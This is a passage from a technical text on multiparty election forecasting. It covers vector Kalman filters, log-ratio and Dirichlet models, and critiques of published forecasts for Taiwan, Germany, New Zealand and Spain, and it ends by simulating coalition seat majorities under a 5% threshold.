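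|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 41 | 0.17 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| B | 30 | 29 | 0.19 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| C | 15 | 18 | 0.23 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| D | 10 | 12 | 0.27 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | 100.7 | 100.0 |

The filters for C and D react faster than those for A and B, so the gains of the small parties appear before the matching losses of the large ones. The total then exceeds 100%, and the excess peaks at 0.7 points after four polls and falls below 0.1 after 20. The total can't drift indefinitely because every filter keeps moving towards polls that add up to 100%.

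Dividing each estimate by the total makes the shares sum to one, but when the total exceeds one, it lowers every party's estimate, including those that are already too low. Here rescaling moves C from 17.0% to 16.8%, although its true support is 18%. Rescaling also doesn't correct the uncertainty of leads.

The steady gain depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio, so the gains are equal if each party's daily volatility, like its sampling error, is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). If a party at 50% has a daily volatility of 0.3 points, equal gains require a volatility of 0.18 points for a party at 10% and 0.13 points for a party at 5%.

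The rule can fail badly, although it is plausible that larger parties move more. Between 23 March and 26 April 2010, Hix and Vivyan's estimate for the Liberal Democrats rose by 9.1 points, while the Conservatives lost 3.2 and Labour 4.0. In a random walk, changes of that size over 34 days correspond to daily volatilities of about 1.6, 0.5 and 0.7 points. One month is too short to estimate volatility well, but with these values and a daily poll of 1,000 people, the gain would have been 0.65 for the Liberal Democrats and 0.31 for the Conservatives.

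The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Hanretty and colleagues start from a party's previous result and add a fraction of the change that the polls show since then:

forecast = previous share + γ × (poll share − previous share)

The fraction γ rises from about 0.45 a year before the election to 0.80 at the end, but on any day it is the same for every party. The changes add up to zero, so the forecasts add up to 100%.

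When each party has a different equation, the shares do not automatically sum to one, so the analyst has to impose the total. Stegmaier (2016), in *Forecasting the 2015 British Election through Party Popularity Functions*, estimated separate equations for the Conservatives, Labour, the Liberal Democrats and others together, with total support fixed at 100%. Fixing the total does not ensure that the individual shares are right. The model predicted that Labour would win the most votes, but the Conservatives did.

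### One filter for all the parties

A vector filter tracks all the parties at once. The estimates form a list m and the poll's shares a list y, and tables of variances and covariances replace the single variances. The table for the poll's sampling error is

R = (diag(p) − pp′)/n

Here diag(p) is a table with the shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and pp′ contains the product of every pair of shares. Each diagonal entry of R is the familiar p_j(1 − p_j)/n, and each of the others is the covariance −p_i × p_j/n. The row for party j adds up to

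[p_j − p_j × (p_1 + … + p_k)]/n = 0

because the shares add up to one. In other words, a poll may be wrong about any party, but its total has no sampling error.

The steps are the same as for one party. With Q as the table of variances and covariances of the daily shocks and I as the identity matrix,

V_prior = V + Q

K = V_prior × (V_prior + R)⁻¹

new estimate = m + K × (y − m)

new V = (I − K) × V_prior

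The gain K is now a table too, so a surprise in one party's share can change the estimate for another.

To see what happens to the total, multiply from the left by 1′, a row of ones, which adds up each column. R is symmetric, so its columns also add up to zero, and 1′R = 0. Therefore

1′(V_prior + R) = 1′V_prior

Multiplying both sides from the right by (V_prior + R)⁻¹ gives 1′ = 1′K. The total of the new estimates is then

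1′m + 1′K(y − m) = 1′m + 1′y − 1′m = 1′y = 1

After every poll, the estimates have the same total as the poll, even if the parties differ in volatility.

If the analyst is certain from the start that true support adds up to 100% and that the daily shocks cancel, each row of V_prior sums to zero. The inverse in the formula for K then does not exist, because one of the shares is redundant. The simplest solution is to drop one party, run the filter on the others and subtract their shares from 100% to get the missing one. The results are the same whichever party the analyst drops. With two parties, only one share remains, and the vector filter becomes Jackman's model.

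In the next example, parties A, B and C have current estimates of 35%, 30% and 35%, with prior variances of 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 squared points. Voters move mainly between A and C, so the covariance between those two is −1.25, and the other two covariances are −0.25. A poll of 1,000 people then shows A level with its current estimate, B 2 points above and C 2 points below.

| Party | Before the poll | Poll | Separate filters | Vector filter |
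|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 35 | 35.00 | 35.25 |
| B | 30 | 32 | 30.38 | 30.38 |
| C | 35 | 33 | 34.21 | 34.37 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 99.59 | 100.00 |

The vector filter raises its estimate for A even though A's share in the poll did not change. B's support is usually stable, so most of its 2-point rise is probably sampling error. A sample with too many B voters has too few of the others, so the poll's 35% probably understates A's support.

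If an analyst filters all but one party separately and gives the last party the remainder, the estimates depend on which party is left out, because separate filters ignore the covariances between parties. Filtering A and B and giving C the rest would put C on 34.62%, while C's own filter gives 34.21%.

The vector filter's main advantage is that it gives the correct uncertainty. For A's lead over C, its standard deviation is 1.75 points. The separate filters estimate this lead almost as accurately, with a true error of 1.76 points, but an analyst who treats them as independent would report an error of 1.34 points.

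The vector filter gives the same estimates as separate filters when V_prior is a multiple of R, so that real movements have the same pattern of variances and covariances as sampling errors. Every party's estimate then moves by the same fraction of its own prediction error, so equal gains are optimal as well as convenient. The analyst still needs the covariances to calculate the uncertainty of a lead.

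Outside that case, the analyst has to specify Q. With eight parties, Q contains 28 separate variances and covariances, and one campaign's polls are barely enough to estimate a single volatility. Making Q a multiple of diag(p) − pp′ reduces the 28 unknowns to one, but assumes that no party is unusually volatile for its size.

Negative shares are also possible. Under a normal distribution, a party estimated at 1.5% with a standard deviation of 1 point has a 7% chance of a share below zero. Models based on log-ratios or the Dirichlet distribution avoid this.

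### Taiwan's 2016 presidential election

*Social Media Would Not Lie* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2018) claims to extend the Kalman filter to more than two candidates by building in the constraint that shares sum to one. It studies Taiwan's presidential election of January 2016, which Tsai Ing-wen won with 56.1% of the vote, ahead of Eric Chu with 31.0% and James Soong with 12.8%.

The filter uses four daily online signals: likes per post on the candidate's Facebook page, tweets that mention the candidate, Google searches, and visits to the campaign homepage. Each signal is the candidate's share of the three candidates' total, averaged over 30 days. A poll supplies only the starting value. The model treats each candidate's support as a random walk and each signal as true support plus zero-mean noise. The gain has four weights, one for each signal.

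Xie and colleagues assume that the noise and the daily shocks each have the same variance for all three candidates, and they present this as a way to express the constraint that the shares sum to 100%. The starting variances are also equal, so all candidates have the same four weights. Since every signal adds up to 100% across the candidates, the equal-gain argument shows that the estimates do too. If the starting poll does not, perhaps because it includes undecided voters, the first updates bring the total to 100%.

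The constraint does not enter the calculation in any other way. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities for the three candidates as if they were independent, so the filter is a set of separate filters with a common gain. But if three errors have equal variances and always add up to zero, the correlation between any two of them must be −0.5. An interval for Tsai's lead over Chu that ignored this would be 18% too narrow. Earlier work had already handled several parties, including Fisher and colleagues on Britain and Walther on Germany and Sweden. Xie and colleagues cite both, though they describe earlier studies as mostly limited to two candidates.

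Assuming equal variances also misstates the uncertainty about individual candidates. If the signals behaved like samples of voters, the variance would be 2.2 times as large for Tsai as for Soong. Using one average variance for all three would make the margin of error about 12% too narrow for Tsai and 31% too wide for Soong. The estimates themselves would be unaffected if real movements differed between candidates in the same proportion as the noise, because the correct gains would then be equal.

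The largest error for any candidate was 2.59 points one day before the election, 4.58 points a week before and 5.87 points a month before. Xie and colleagues report that the filter was more accurate than most of the final polls from ten pollsters. A version that used polls for voters over 50 and the online estimate for everyone else had errors of 0.23 to 3.07 points. Tsai won by 25 points, so errors of this size did not put the prediction of the winner at risk, though they would have in a close race.

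The results also depend on the analyst's choices. When Xie and colleagues replaced Facebook likes with comments, the errors the day before the election were 5.42 points for Tsai, 4.86 for Chu and 0.56 for Soong. The filter's starting values also mattered, although Xie and colleagues describe it as insensitive to them. Changing them moved the election-day estimate by up to 1.6 points for Tsai and up to 2.7 points for Soong, and the change for Soong was larger than the headline error.

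A more basic weakness is that the model has no bias term. Even pollsters who try to interview a representative sample have house effects of several points, and there is less reason to expect a candidate's share of Facebook likes to equal their share of the vote. More than 80% of the tweets in the study were news items rather than opinions. If one signal is persistently too high for a candidate, the filter can only treat the gap as noise and give that signal less weight. If all four signals lean the same way, the filter does not correct for it.

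The filter calculates each signal's gain, or weight, without using the election result. A signal gets a high weight if it stays close to the filter's own estimate, which in turn follows the signals with high weights. The gain therefore measures agreement among the signals rather than their accuracy. Likes had the highest gain throughout, and Xie and colleagues conclude that they were the strongest indicator of the result, but a high gain alone does not show this.

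The 30-day averages also make the errors in consecutive values far from independent, because those values share 29 of their 30 days. The data behind each value are about two weeks old on average. This casts doubt on the study's estimate that a controversy on the eve of the vote, in which a 16-year-old Taiwanese singer apologised on video after showing Taiwan's flag, raised Tsai's share by 3.66 points. Each new day replaces the one 30 days earlier, so it can change the average by at most 3.3 points, and only if the candidate's daily share was 0% on the old day and 100% on the new one. Even over several days, a 3.66-point effect would require an extraordinary change in the daily data.

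Xie and colleagues tested the method on one election whose result they already knew. They accept that likes may not be the best signal elsewhere and argue that combining several signals reduces this risk. That would help if the signals' errors were independent, but all four measure online attention, so a candidate who attracts more attention than votes could lead on all of them.

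## Log-ratio and Dirichlet models for several parties

Jackman has named two ways to extend his model to the vote shares of several parties, which must add up to 100%. One converts the shares to log-ratios, which can take any value, and models those as a random walk. The other models the shares with a Dirichlet distribution, which allows only positive shares that add up to 100%. The log-ratio model is more flexible but usually requires simulation, while the Dirichlet model requires only simple arithmetic.

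### From shares to log-ratios and back

Choose one party as the reference and call it party K. The log-ratio of any other party j is

x_j = log(p_j/p_K)

With K parties there are K − 1 log-ratios. The inverse is

p_j = exp(x_j)/(1 + Σ exp(x_i))

p_K = 1/(1 + Σ exp(x_i))

where the sums cover every party except the reference. All the shares have the same denominator, which is the total of their numerators, so they always add up to 100%.

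Suppose three parties have 40%, 35% and 25%, and the third is the reference. The log-ratios are log(40/25) = 0.470 and log(35/25) = 0.336. A shock of 0.1 to the first raises it to 0.570 and leaves the second unchanged. The exponentials are now 1.768 and 1.400, and adding 1 for the reference party gives a denominator of 4.168. The new shares are 1.768/4.168 = 42.4%, 1.400/4.168 = 33.6% and 1/4.168 = 24.0%.

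The first party gains 2.4 points, and the other two lose support in proportion to their size. A small shock to one party's log-ratio changes its share p by roughly the shock times p(1 − p), so the same shock of 0.1 would give a party on 5% only half a point. Stoetzer, Neunhoeffer and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Elections in Multiparty Systems*, give a similar example and call such a change in one day "a rather unusually big jump". For a party on 40%, a daily volatility of 0.3 points corresponds to about 0.0125 on the log-ratio scale.

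### Why simulation replaces the exact Kalman filter

When a pollster sorts n respondents into several parties, the counts follow a multinomial distribution, the extension of the binomial to more than two categories. In terms of the log-ratios, the probability of the counts y_j is proportional to

exp(Σ y_j × x_j)/(1 + Σ exp(x_j))^n

The Kalman filter relies on a normal prior and a normal likelihood giving a normal posterior, which a mean and a table of variances describe completely. If the likelihood is this expression, the posterior is not normal, so a mean and variances no longer hold all the information from the earlier polls, and the update has no exact formula.

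An analyst can still use the filter as an approximation by converting each poll's shares into log-ratios. In large samples the log-ratios are nearly normal, with variance (1/p_j + 1/p_K)/n and a covariance of 1/(n × p_K) between any two. For a poll of 1,000 people and shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the two log-ratios have standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.083 and a correlation of 0.60. The vector filter from the previous section then works as before.

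The approximation is poor for very small parties. If a party has 0.3% support, about one in twenty polls of 1,000 people will include none of its supporters, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The multinomial distribution allows counts of zero, so a program like Stan can simulate the model without converting the polls to log-ratios.

### The model of Stoetzer and colleagues

Stoetzer and colleagues combine multinomial polls with a backward random walk. For a poll by company c on day t, with support and house effects now lists on the log-ratio scale,

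counts ~ Multinomial(expected shares, sample size)

log-ratios of the expected shares = α_t + δ_c

α_t = α_(t+1) + shock

The walk starts on election day, with a fundamentals forecast as the prior on the result.

A house effect that is constant on the log-ratio scale is larger in percentage points for a party with more support. An effect of 0.1 adds 0.5 points to a party on 5% and 0.9 points to a party on 10%. This pattern is plausible if a firm reaches one party's supporters more easily than other voters. The prior on house effects has a standard deviation of 1, which is very loose, since a bias of one standard deviation could turn 40% into 64%.

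Two rules determine the level. Each company's effects sum to zero across parties, and each party's effects sum to zero across companies. The first rule doesn't affect the shares, because adding the same number to the logarithm of every party's share leaves the shares unchanged after rescaling to 100%. The second is the zero-average rule again.

The shocks can have a different volatility for each log-ratio, and they can be correlated. These correlations are harder to interpret than they look, because every log-ratio has the same reference party in its denominator. If the reference party alone loses support, all the log-ratios rise together. If the logarithm of each party's support receives an independent shock with the same variance, the shocks to any two log-ratios have a correlation of 0.5. A model whose log-ratios receive uncorrelated shocks of equal variance would not treat the parties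 alike. With three parties that have equal support, it would make the reference party's share 37% less volatile than the other two.

For 2017 the model had six log-ratios, with the Social Democrats (SPD) as the reference. Stoetzer, Neunhoeffer and colleagues, in *Online Appendix Forecasting Elections in Multi-Party Systems*, point out two positive correlations. One, of 0.29, is between the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and the Left Party, and they see in it a common populist trend. The other, of 0.28, is between the Greens and the conservative CDU/CSU, which may both have profited from the SPD's decline. (The table they print has zeros above the diagonal and diagonal entries below 1, so it is apparently a triangular factor of the correlation matrix. Multiplying it out leaves these two figures the same.)

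Changes in the SPD's own support could produce both correlations without any link between the other parties. The prior also pulls the estimates toward zero. Stoetzer and colleagues chose it to allow moderate correlations, but with six log-ratios it puts 95% of the probability for each correlation between about −0.19 and 0.19. Two estimates were well outside that range, so the polls probably pointed to even stronger correlations.

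The fundamentals forecast comes from a Dirichlet regression, which predicts all the parties' shares at once. It has three predictors: the party's previous result, its average in polls from 230 to 200 days before the vote, and whether it holds the chancellorship. Their weights can drift from one election to the next. In Germany, the previous result has become less informative since the 1950s and the early polls have become more informative. The effect of holding the chancellorship is not distinguishable from zero.

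Stan estimates the fundamentals and the polls together. It runs six simulations of 1,000 rounds each and discards the first half of each, which leaves 3,000 draws. Tests on earlier elections showed that the forecasts were overconfident, because the model uses only the current campaign's polls and doesn't account for past polling errors. Stoetzer and colleagues therefore add an error to each party's forecast share, whose size depends on how far polls missed in previous elections.

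### Forecasts of German elections

Two days before the September 2017 federal election, the model gave the following forecast. The intervals have a probability of five in six (83%), which Stoetzer and colleagues chose because it is the chance of not rolling a six with a die.

| Party | Forecast | 83% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 36.2 | 30.7 to 41.5 | 32.9 |
| SPD | 22.1 | 19.8 to 24.2 | 20.5 |
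| AfD | 9.8 | 7.4 to 12.5 | 12.6 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 9.2 | 7.2 to 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Left Party | 9.2 | 7.2 to 11.4 | 9.2 |
| Greens | 7.8 | 5.9 to 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Others | 5.7 | 3.8 to 7.8 | 5.0 |

Six of the seven intervals contain the result, and the AfD's result fell outside its interval by a tenth of a point. The root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, was 1.88 points. The forecast from the fundamentals alone had an error of 4.22 points, mainly because it put the SPD on 30.1%. The fundamentals also skewed the combined model early in the campaign. Its 95% interval for the SPD 148 days before the vote ran from 21.7% to 37.6% and did not include the result.

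To see how much the model adds to the polls, Stoetzer and colleagues compared it with a plain average of the polls from the previous 35 days. The next table gives the root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, for five German elections from 2002 to 2017 and three New Zealand elections from 2011 to 2017.

| Days before the vote | Germany, model | Germany, poll average | New Zealand, model | New Zealand, poll average |
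|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.79 | 2.07 | 1.84 | 2.12 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.99 | 2.41 |
| 36 | 2.88 | 2.89 | 4.66 | 3.68 |
| 64 | 3.07 | 3.10 | 4.82 | 4.17 |
| 92 | 3.33 | 3.27 | 5.37 | 4.09 |
| 148 | 3.45 | 3.53 | 6.73 | 3.99 |

In Germany the model was about 0.3 points better than the average in the last days before the vote, but no better a month or more before it. The polls in a 35-day window are on average more than two weeks old, so some of the late advantage may come simply from giving recent polls more weight, and an average over a shorter window would have been a harder test.

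House effects made little difference in 2017. A version without them had an error of 2.01 points two days before the vote, slightly worse than the full model, but it did slightly better in four of the seven comparisons at different times. One would expect this under the zero-average rule when every firm polls about equally often.

The same team's forecast of 30 January for the February 2025 election was close for most parties. It had the CDU/CSU on 29.2%, the AfD on 20.4% and the SPD on 16.2%, against preliminary results of 28.5%, 20.8% and 16.4% (Forschungsgruppe Wahlen, 2025). But it put the Left Party on 4.1%, with an upper limit of 5.3%, and the party won 8.8%. A later forecast, with newer polls, put the party on 7.5%, with an interval that included the result.

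On the logit scale, a rise from 4.1% to 8.8% is a change of 0.81 in 24 days. A random walk would routinely produce such a change only if its daily volatility were about 0.17, more than ten times the 0.0125 that corresponds to ordinary movement in a large party. In 2021 the model had also missed a late surge by the SPD. The team has suggested adding a local trend to capture momentum, though this makes long forecasts unreliable.

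### Two models of New Zealand

A poor fundamentals forecast harmed the predictions more in New Zealand. Polls from the right stage of the campaign were available only from 2005, so Stoetzer and colleagues had very few elections to estimate the regression from. The regression predicted 22.1% for Labour in 2017. The party changed its leader 53 days before the vote, rose quickly in the polls under Jacinda Ardern and won 36.9%.

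The combined forecast 148 days before that election had an error of 8.4 points, larger than that of either the fundamentals (7.7) or the poll average (4.3), so it cannot have been a simple weighted average of the two. New polls had corrected most of the error by the end of the campaign. The final forecast had National on 45.9% and Labour on 35.3%, and National won 44.4%. Its error across five categories was 1.46 points, against 1.30 for the plain poll average. Four of the five 83% intervals contained the result, but those for the two main parties were 13 to 14 points wide.

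Peter Ellis modelled the same election without log-ratios or fundamentals. His model, described in freerangestats.info's *New Zealand general election forecasts*, applies Jackman's approach to six parties and an "other" category. It uses the 2011 and 2014 election results as anchors, so the house effects need not average zero. It covers every pollster with at least two polls since 2011, including two that had stopped publishing, because their old polls help estimate opinion at the time the others were polling. According to Free Range Stats, the largest house effect was Bauer Media Insights' overestimate of the Greens by about four points.

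In Ellis's code, each party's share in a poll has its own normal distribution around the party's latent support plus the house effect, so the model leaves out the covariance between the parties' sampling errors. Ellis multiplied the standard errors by an inflation factor to allow for non-sampling errors. The model links the parties through correlated daily shocks. The shocks were independent at first, and Ellis added the correlation on the day he published the model.

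The model takes a lot of computation. The 2017 version took over an hour to run, and freerangestats.info's *Forecasts for the 2020 New Zealand elections using R and Stan* (2020) puts the number of unknowns for 2020 at around 25,000. Most of these are the support for seven parties on each of 3,223 days. The model's code is only 133 lines long.

Ellis suspected that the random walk was "just plain wrong" and would have preferred to start from a political-science forecast and update it with polls. Stoetzer and colleagues did this with his polling data, and in 2017 it made the early forecasts much worse. Ellis instead combined the state-space model with a second model that extrapolated recent trends, but he dropped the second model in 2020 because trends are hard to extrapolate well.

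NZ Herald's *Poll of Polls* largely reproduces Ellis's model for the 2023 election, and its documentation says that the random walk is unlikely to be true but works well enough. Ellis's 2020 version also used historical swings towards and away from the government. The newspaper left the swings out because New Zealand had recently changed prime minister.

### The Dirichlet filter

A Dirichlet distribution for K parties has K positive parameters, a_1 to a_K, with total A. The expected share of party k is m_k = a_k/A, its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(A + 1), and the covariance between two shares is −m_i × m_j/(A + 1). Apart from the extra 1, the variances and covariances are the same as for party shares in a simple random sample of A people, so one can think of the parameters as numbers of respondents. With a = (400, 350, 250), the uncertainty about the shares is about the same as it would be after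 one poll of 1,000 people, with no other information.

Stoetzer and Orlowski, in *Estimating Coalition Majorities during Political Campaigns based on Pre-election Polls*, use this distribution in a filter designed to calculate the chances that coalitions have majority support. Before a new poll arrives, the filter multiplies the old parameters by a discount factor λ between 0 and 1. It then adds the number of respondents who chose each party:

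a_t = Y_t + λ × a_(t−1)

The discount leaves the estimated shares unchanged but makes them less certain, as the prediction step of the Kalman filter does. Adding the poll's counts to the Dirichlet parameters is an exact update, because a Dirichlet prior and a multinomial poll always give a Dirichlet posterior.

If a = (400, 350, 250), λ = 0.35 and a new poll of 1,000 people has counts of (380, 370, 250), discounting gives (140, 122.5, 87.5), the equivalent of 350 respondents. Adding the poll gives (520, 492.5, 337.5), which total 1,350, so the new estimates are 38.5%, 36.5% and 25.0%. The standard deviation is 1.3 points for the first party's share and 2.4 points for its lead over the second.

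The poll supplies 1,000 of the 1,350 respondents, so every party's estimate moves 74% of the way from the old figure to the poll's figure. The Dirichlet filter gives all the parties this same gain, so the total stays at 100%.

Stoetzer and Orlowski derive the discount by raising the whole prior density to the power λ. This turns each parameter into λ × a_k + (1 − λ), but their update uses only λ × a_k. In the example, the omitted constant is 0.65 of a respondent per party, and including it would change the estimates by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The omission matters only after a long gap without polls, when the full formula would bring every parameter close to 1, which is a uniform distribution over the possible vote shares, while the simpler one would keep shrinking the parameters toward zero.

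The filter starts with every parameter at 1, so the first poll determines the estimate almost completely. Stoetzer and Orlowski choose λ by maximum likelihood, just as an analyst can choose ω. Write b for the discounted parameters λ × a_(t−1), B for their total and N for the sample size. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is

log L(λ) = Σ_t [log Γ(B) − log Γ(B + N) + Σ_k (log Γ(b_k + y_k) − log Γ(b_k))]

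where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. With only one unknown, an ordinary numerical search is enough. Ellis's model, by comparison, needs simulation for thousands of unknowns.

### What a low discount factor means

Stoetzer and Orlowski applied the filter to German federal elections from 1994 to 2017. They combined all pollsters' respondents by week, so each step of the filter is one week. Their estimates of λ were between 0.3 and 0.4 for the more recent elections and between 0.59 and 0.74 for earlier ones, which had fewer polls and more weeks without any.

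With λ at 0.35 and equally large polls every week, the gain settles at 1 − λ = 0.65. This week's polls have 65% of the weight, last week's 23% and those of the week before 8%. The filter therefore follows the polls closely and adapts quickly to jumps, such as the Left Party's rise three months before the 2005 election. But including older polls makes the standard deviation only 19% smaller than using this week's polls alone.

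Stoetzer and Orlowski write that with such low values the model treats support as "almost time-independent". But λ can be this low even when opinion changes little from week to week. If the polls contain 8,000 interviews a week and a party has 40%, a λ of 0.35 corresponds to a weekly change with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or 0.23 points a day, which is an ordinary value. Last week's polls get little weight because 8,000 new interviews have so little sampling error. With the same volatility but only 1,250 interviews a week, λ would be 0.65, so the sparser polling before the earlier elections could explain their higher estimates.

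The estimate of λ may also be low for other reasons. The model has no house effects, so if different firms publish in different weeks, it treats differences between the firms as changes in support. In an extreme case, two firms poll in alternate weeks, one of them 2 points too high for a party and the other 2 points too low. With λ at 0.35, the party's estimate will alternately rise and fall by 1.9 points each week even if no voter changes their mind. A single λ also has to suit every party. If one party surges, as the SPD did in early 2017 after it chose Martin Schulz as its candidate, λ must be low enough for the model to follow the surge, and the estimates for stable parties are then noisier than necessary.

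The discount is an odd way to model changes in opinion. A random walk adds a fixed variance each week, but the discount multiplies the existing variance by about 1/λ. If pollsters quadruple their interviews and λ stays the same, the filter's assumed volatility falls by half, although voters have not changed. The uncertainty also grows exponentially when there are no new polls. The table compares the filter with a random walk that has the same uncertainty after one week. It continues the example of a party on 40%, starting from the steady state with 8,000 interviews a week.

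| Weeks without a poll | Standard deviation, random walk | Standard deviation, Dirichlet filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 25 |

Stoetzer and Orlowski acknowledge that the variance "increases heavily" and present the estimates as snapshots of current opinion. They recommend adding other predictors to make forecasts.

### What the Dirichlet filter leaves out

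House effects are the most serious omission, and adding up the respondents of several firms hides which firm interviewed them. One could first adjust the counts with house effects from another model, but the filter would then treat those corrections as exact. Adding up respondents also assumes that 8,000 interviews from several firms are as good as one random sample of 8,000. The resulting standard deviation of 0.4 points does not allow for an error that all the firms share.

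In a Dirichlet distribution, the shares alone also determine the correlations between parties, which are all negative. In the worked example, the correlation between the two largest parties is −0.60, whatever the polls show about which parties exchange voters. If voters move mainly between the SPD and the Greens while the CDU/CSU is stable, a log-ratio model can estimate this pattern from the polls, but the Dirichlet filter can't, because it assumes that real movements have the same pattern as sampling errors.

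In return, the filter gives the right uncertainty for leads and combined shares when that assumption holds, with far less computation than a log-ratio model. Stoetzer and Orlowski report that in Germany the filter matched the final outcomes better than separate linear models for each party. Their comparison concerns coalition majorities and does not test the filter against a log-ratio model with house effects.

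### Small parties and "others"

On a logarithmic scale, a small party's support moves by few percentage points, even when the change is large relative to its size. This is usually reasonable, but it makes a breakthrough look almost impossible. The Spanish party Ciudadanos rose from 0.9% in early 2014 to 13.9% at the general election of December 2015, a change of 2.9 on the logit scale in about 700 days. For such a change to be ordinary, the daily volatility would have to be 0.11, about nine times the 0.0125 for a large party. A model that estimates a separate volatility for each party can estimate a value that high, but only after the rise is well under way.

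Many polls don't report small parties separately. Suppose that the Dirichlet parameters for four parties after discounting are (140, 122.5, 52.5, 35), and that a new poll reports only the two largest parties and 250 respondents for "others". The poll measures the combined support of the third and fourth parties but not how it divides between them. Splitting the 250 respondents 60 to 40, as in the current estimate, leaves the estimated division the same but cuts its standard deviation from 5.2 to 2.7 points, even though the poll contains no evidence about the division. The exact calculation updates only the combined share and keeps the uncertainty about the division. The result is no longer a Dirichlet distribution, so the simple update rule no longer applies.

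In a simulated log-ratio model, the program can add up the expected shares of the parties that a poll groups as "others" and compare the sum with the poll's figure. The Stan forum post *Polling model with latent correlated random walk* deals with a harder case, in which polls of US presidential races offer different sets of candidates and some have no "Other" option. A random walk with correlated shocks lets the model adjust its estimate for "Other" on days when no poll offered that choice. For example, if Donald Trump gains and "Other" usually moves in the opposite direction, the estimate for "Other" falls.

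Comparing such polls requires an assumption about what voters do when their preferred answer is missing. Suppose support is 48% for A, 42% for B and 10% for others. If those who prefer another candidate divide between A and B in the same ratio as everyone else, A will lead by 53.3% to 46.7% in a poll without the "other" option, and the log-ratio of A to B will be unchanged. But if seven in ten of them choose B, A will lead by only 51% to 49%. In a model that assumes an unchanged ratio, the effect of the question will then appear as a shift towards B.

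### Candidates who enter or withdraw

Withdrawals, which are routine in contests such as US presidential primaries, raise the same issue. If the third party in the example with 40%, 35% and 25% drops out, deleting it from either model and rescaling gives 53.3% for the first party and 46.7% for the second. But if four-fifths of its supporters prefer the second party, that party actually leads by 55% to 45%. Polls that ask for second choices can show this in advance, unlike past data on first choices.

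When a party enters, the Dirichlet filter catches up quickly if λ is low. With 8,000 interviews a week and λ at 0.35, the filter would estimate a new party with 5% support and a starting parameter of 1 at 3.3%, 4.4% and 4.8% in its first three weeks. A forecast that depends on past elections has more trouble with new parties. Stoetzer and colleagues set a new party's previous result to zero, so early polls are the main evidence about it. A party that did not exist 200 days before the vote lacks those polls too.

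The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a new party in 2024 that had split from the Left Party, shows how hard such cases are to forecast. The same group's forecasts for the September 2024 state elections in Saxony and Thuringia, published two days before the votes, gave the BSW 17.4% and 22.9%. It won 11.8% and 15.8%, outside the 83% interval both times, while the forecasts for established parties were mostly close. For the federal election, the forecast of 30 January 2025 gave the party 6.1%, with an interval from 3.1% to 9.7%. It won 4.98%, according to the official count in Bundeswahlleiterin's *Bundestagswahl 2025, Arbeitstabellen*.

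Spain in 2015 was an extreme case, because Ciudadanos and another newcomer, Podemos, took more than 30% of the seats between them. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon, 2019) replaces the missing electoral history with a large pre-election survey, in which about 17,500 people told Spain's public research centre how they intended to vote. The questions already included the new parties.

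Their method has three parts. First, a multinomial regression estimates how likely people are to vote for each party given their province, community size, sex, age, education and employment. Combinations of these characteristics define 8,424 groups. Weighting each group's estimate by its census population gives an estimate for each province, which corrects for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the survey.

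The second part is a model of polling errors, which they estimated from 157 polls in the last 30 days before the five elections from 1996 to 2011:

poll − result = house effect + election effect + trend × days to the vote + remaining error

The election effect is the shared polling error. In the earlier elections, pollsters had collectively misjudged the gap between the two main parties by as much as 7 points.

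Finally, the method simulates many possible results from the survey model and weights each one by how likely the published polls would be if that result were true. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues deliberately made the survey model vague about the national vote, and they estimate that it gets 35% of the weight in the national forecast and the polls get the rest. Adding the polls considerably improved the forecasts for Podemos and the conservative People's Party, but helped less with Ciudadanos.

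The approach needs a survey far larger than an ordinary poll, and it works only once a party is established enough for the survey to ask about it. There is also little evidence of how accurate it is for new parties. Garcia Montalvo and colleagues compared accuracy only for the two traditional parties, to be fair to rival methods that depend on past results, so the comparison does not show whether their method predicts new parties' results better than a simple average of the polls.

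## From vote shares to seats and coalitions

In a parliamentary system, vote shares matter mainly because they determine who has a majority of seats, and electoral rules can make a tiny difference in votes decisive. In Germany, for example, a party with 4.9% of the vote usually gets no seats, while one with 5.0% gets about 35.

To estimate the probability that a coalition wins a majority, an analyst simulates the election thousands of times. Each time, the analyst draws a complete set of party shares from the model's joint distribution, converts them to seats using the electoral rule, and records which coalitions have a majority. A coalition's estimated probability is the proportion of simulations in which it has a majority.

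### Applying a 5% threshold

In a proportional system with a 5% threshold, parties below 5% get no seats. Each remaining party's seat share in a draw is its vote share divided by the total vote share of the remaining parties. In the following example, parties A and B want to govern together, E is close to the threshold, and "others" are parties too small to win seats.

| Draw | A | B | C | D | E | Others | Seats for A and B | Majority? |
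|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 52.3% | Yes |
| 2 | 29.0 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 49.0% | No |
| 3 | 31.5 | 16.0 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 51.2% | Yes |

A and B together have less than half the votes in every draw, but for a majority they need only more than half of the votes for parties that win seats. In the first draw, E misses the threshold, so 12% of the votes go to parties without seats and A and B need more than 44.0%. In the second, E wins seats and they need more than 46.4%. They have a majority in two of the three draws, so the estimated probability is 67%. With 10,000 draws, the standard error from simulation is at most half a percentage point.

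Applying the rule just once, to the average shares, would be a mistake. Suppose E's estimated share is 4.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The rule applied to 4.8% gives E no seats, although E has a 34% chance of clearing the threshold. If it does, it will win about 36 seats in a parliament of 630. E's average over all draws is about 12 seats, which is not a possible result.

### Why correlations matter

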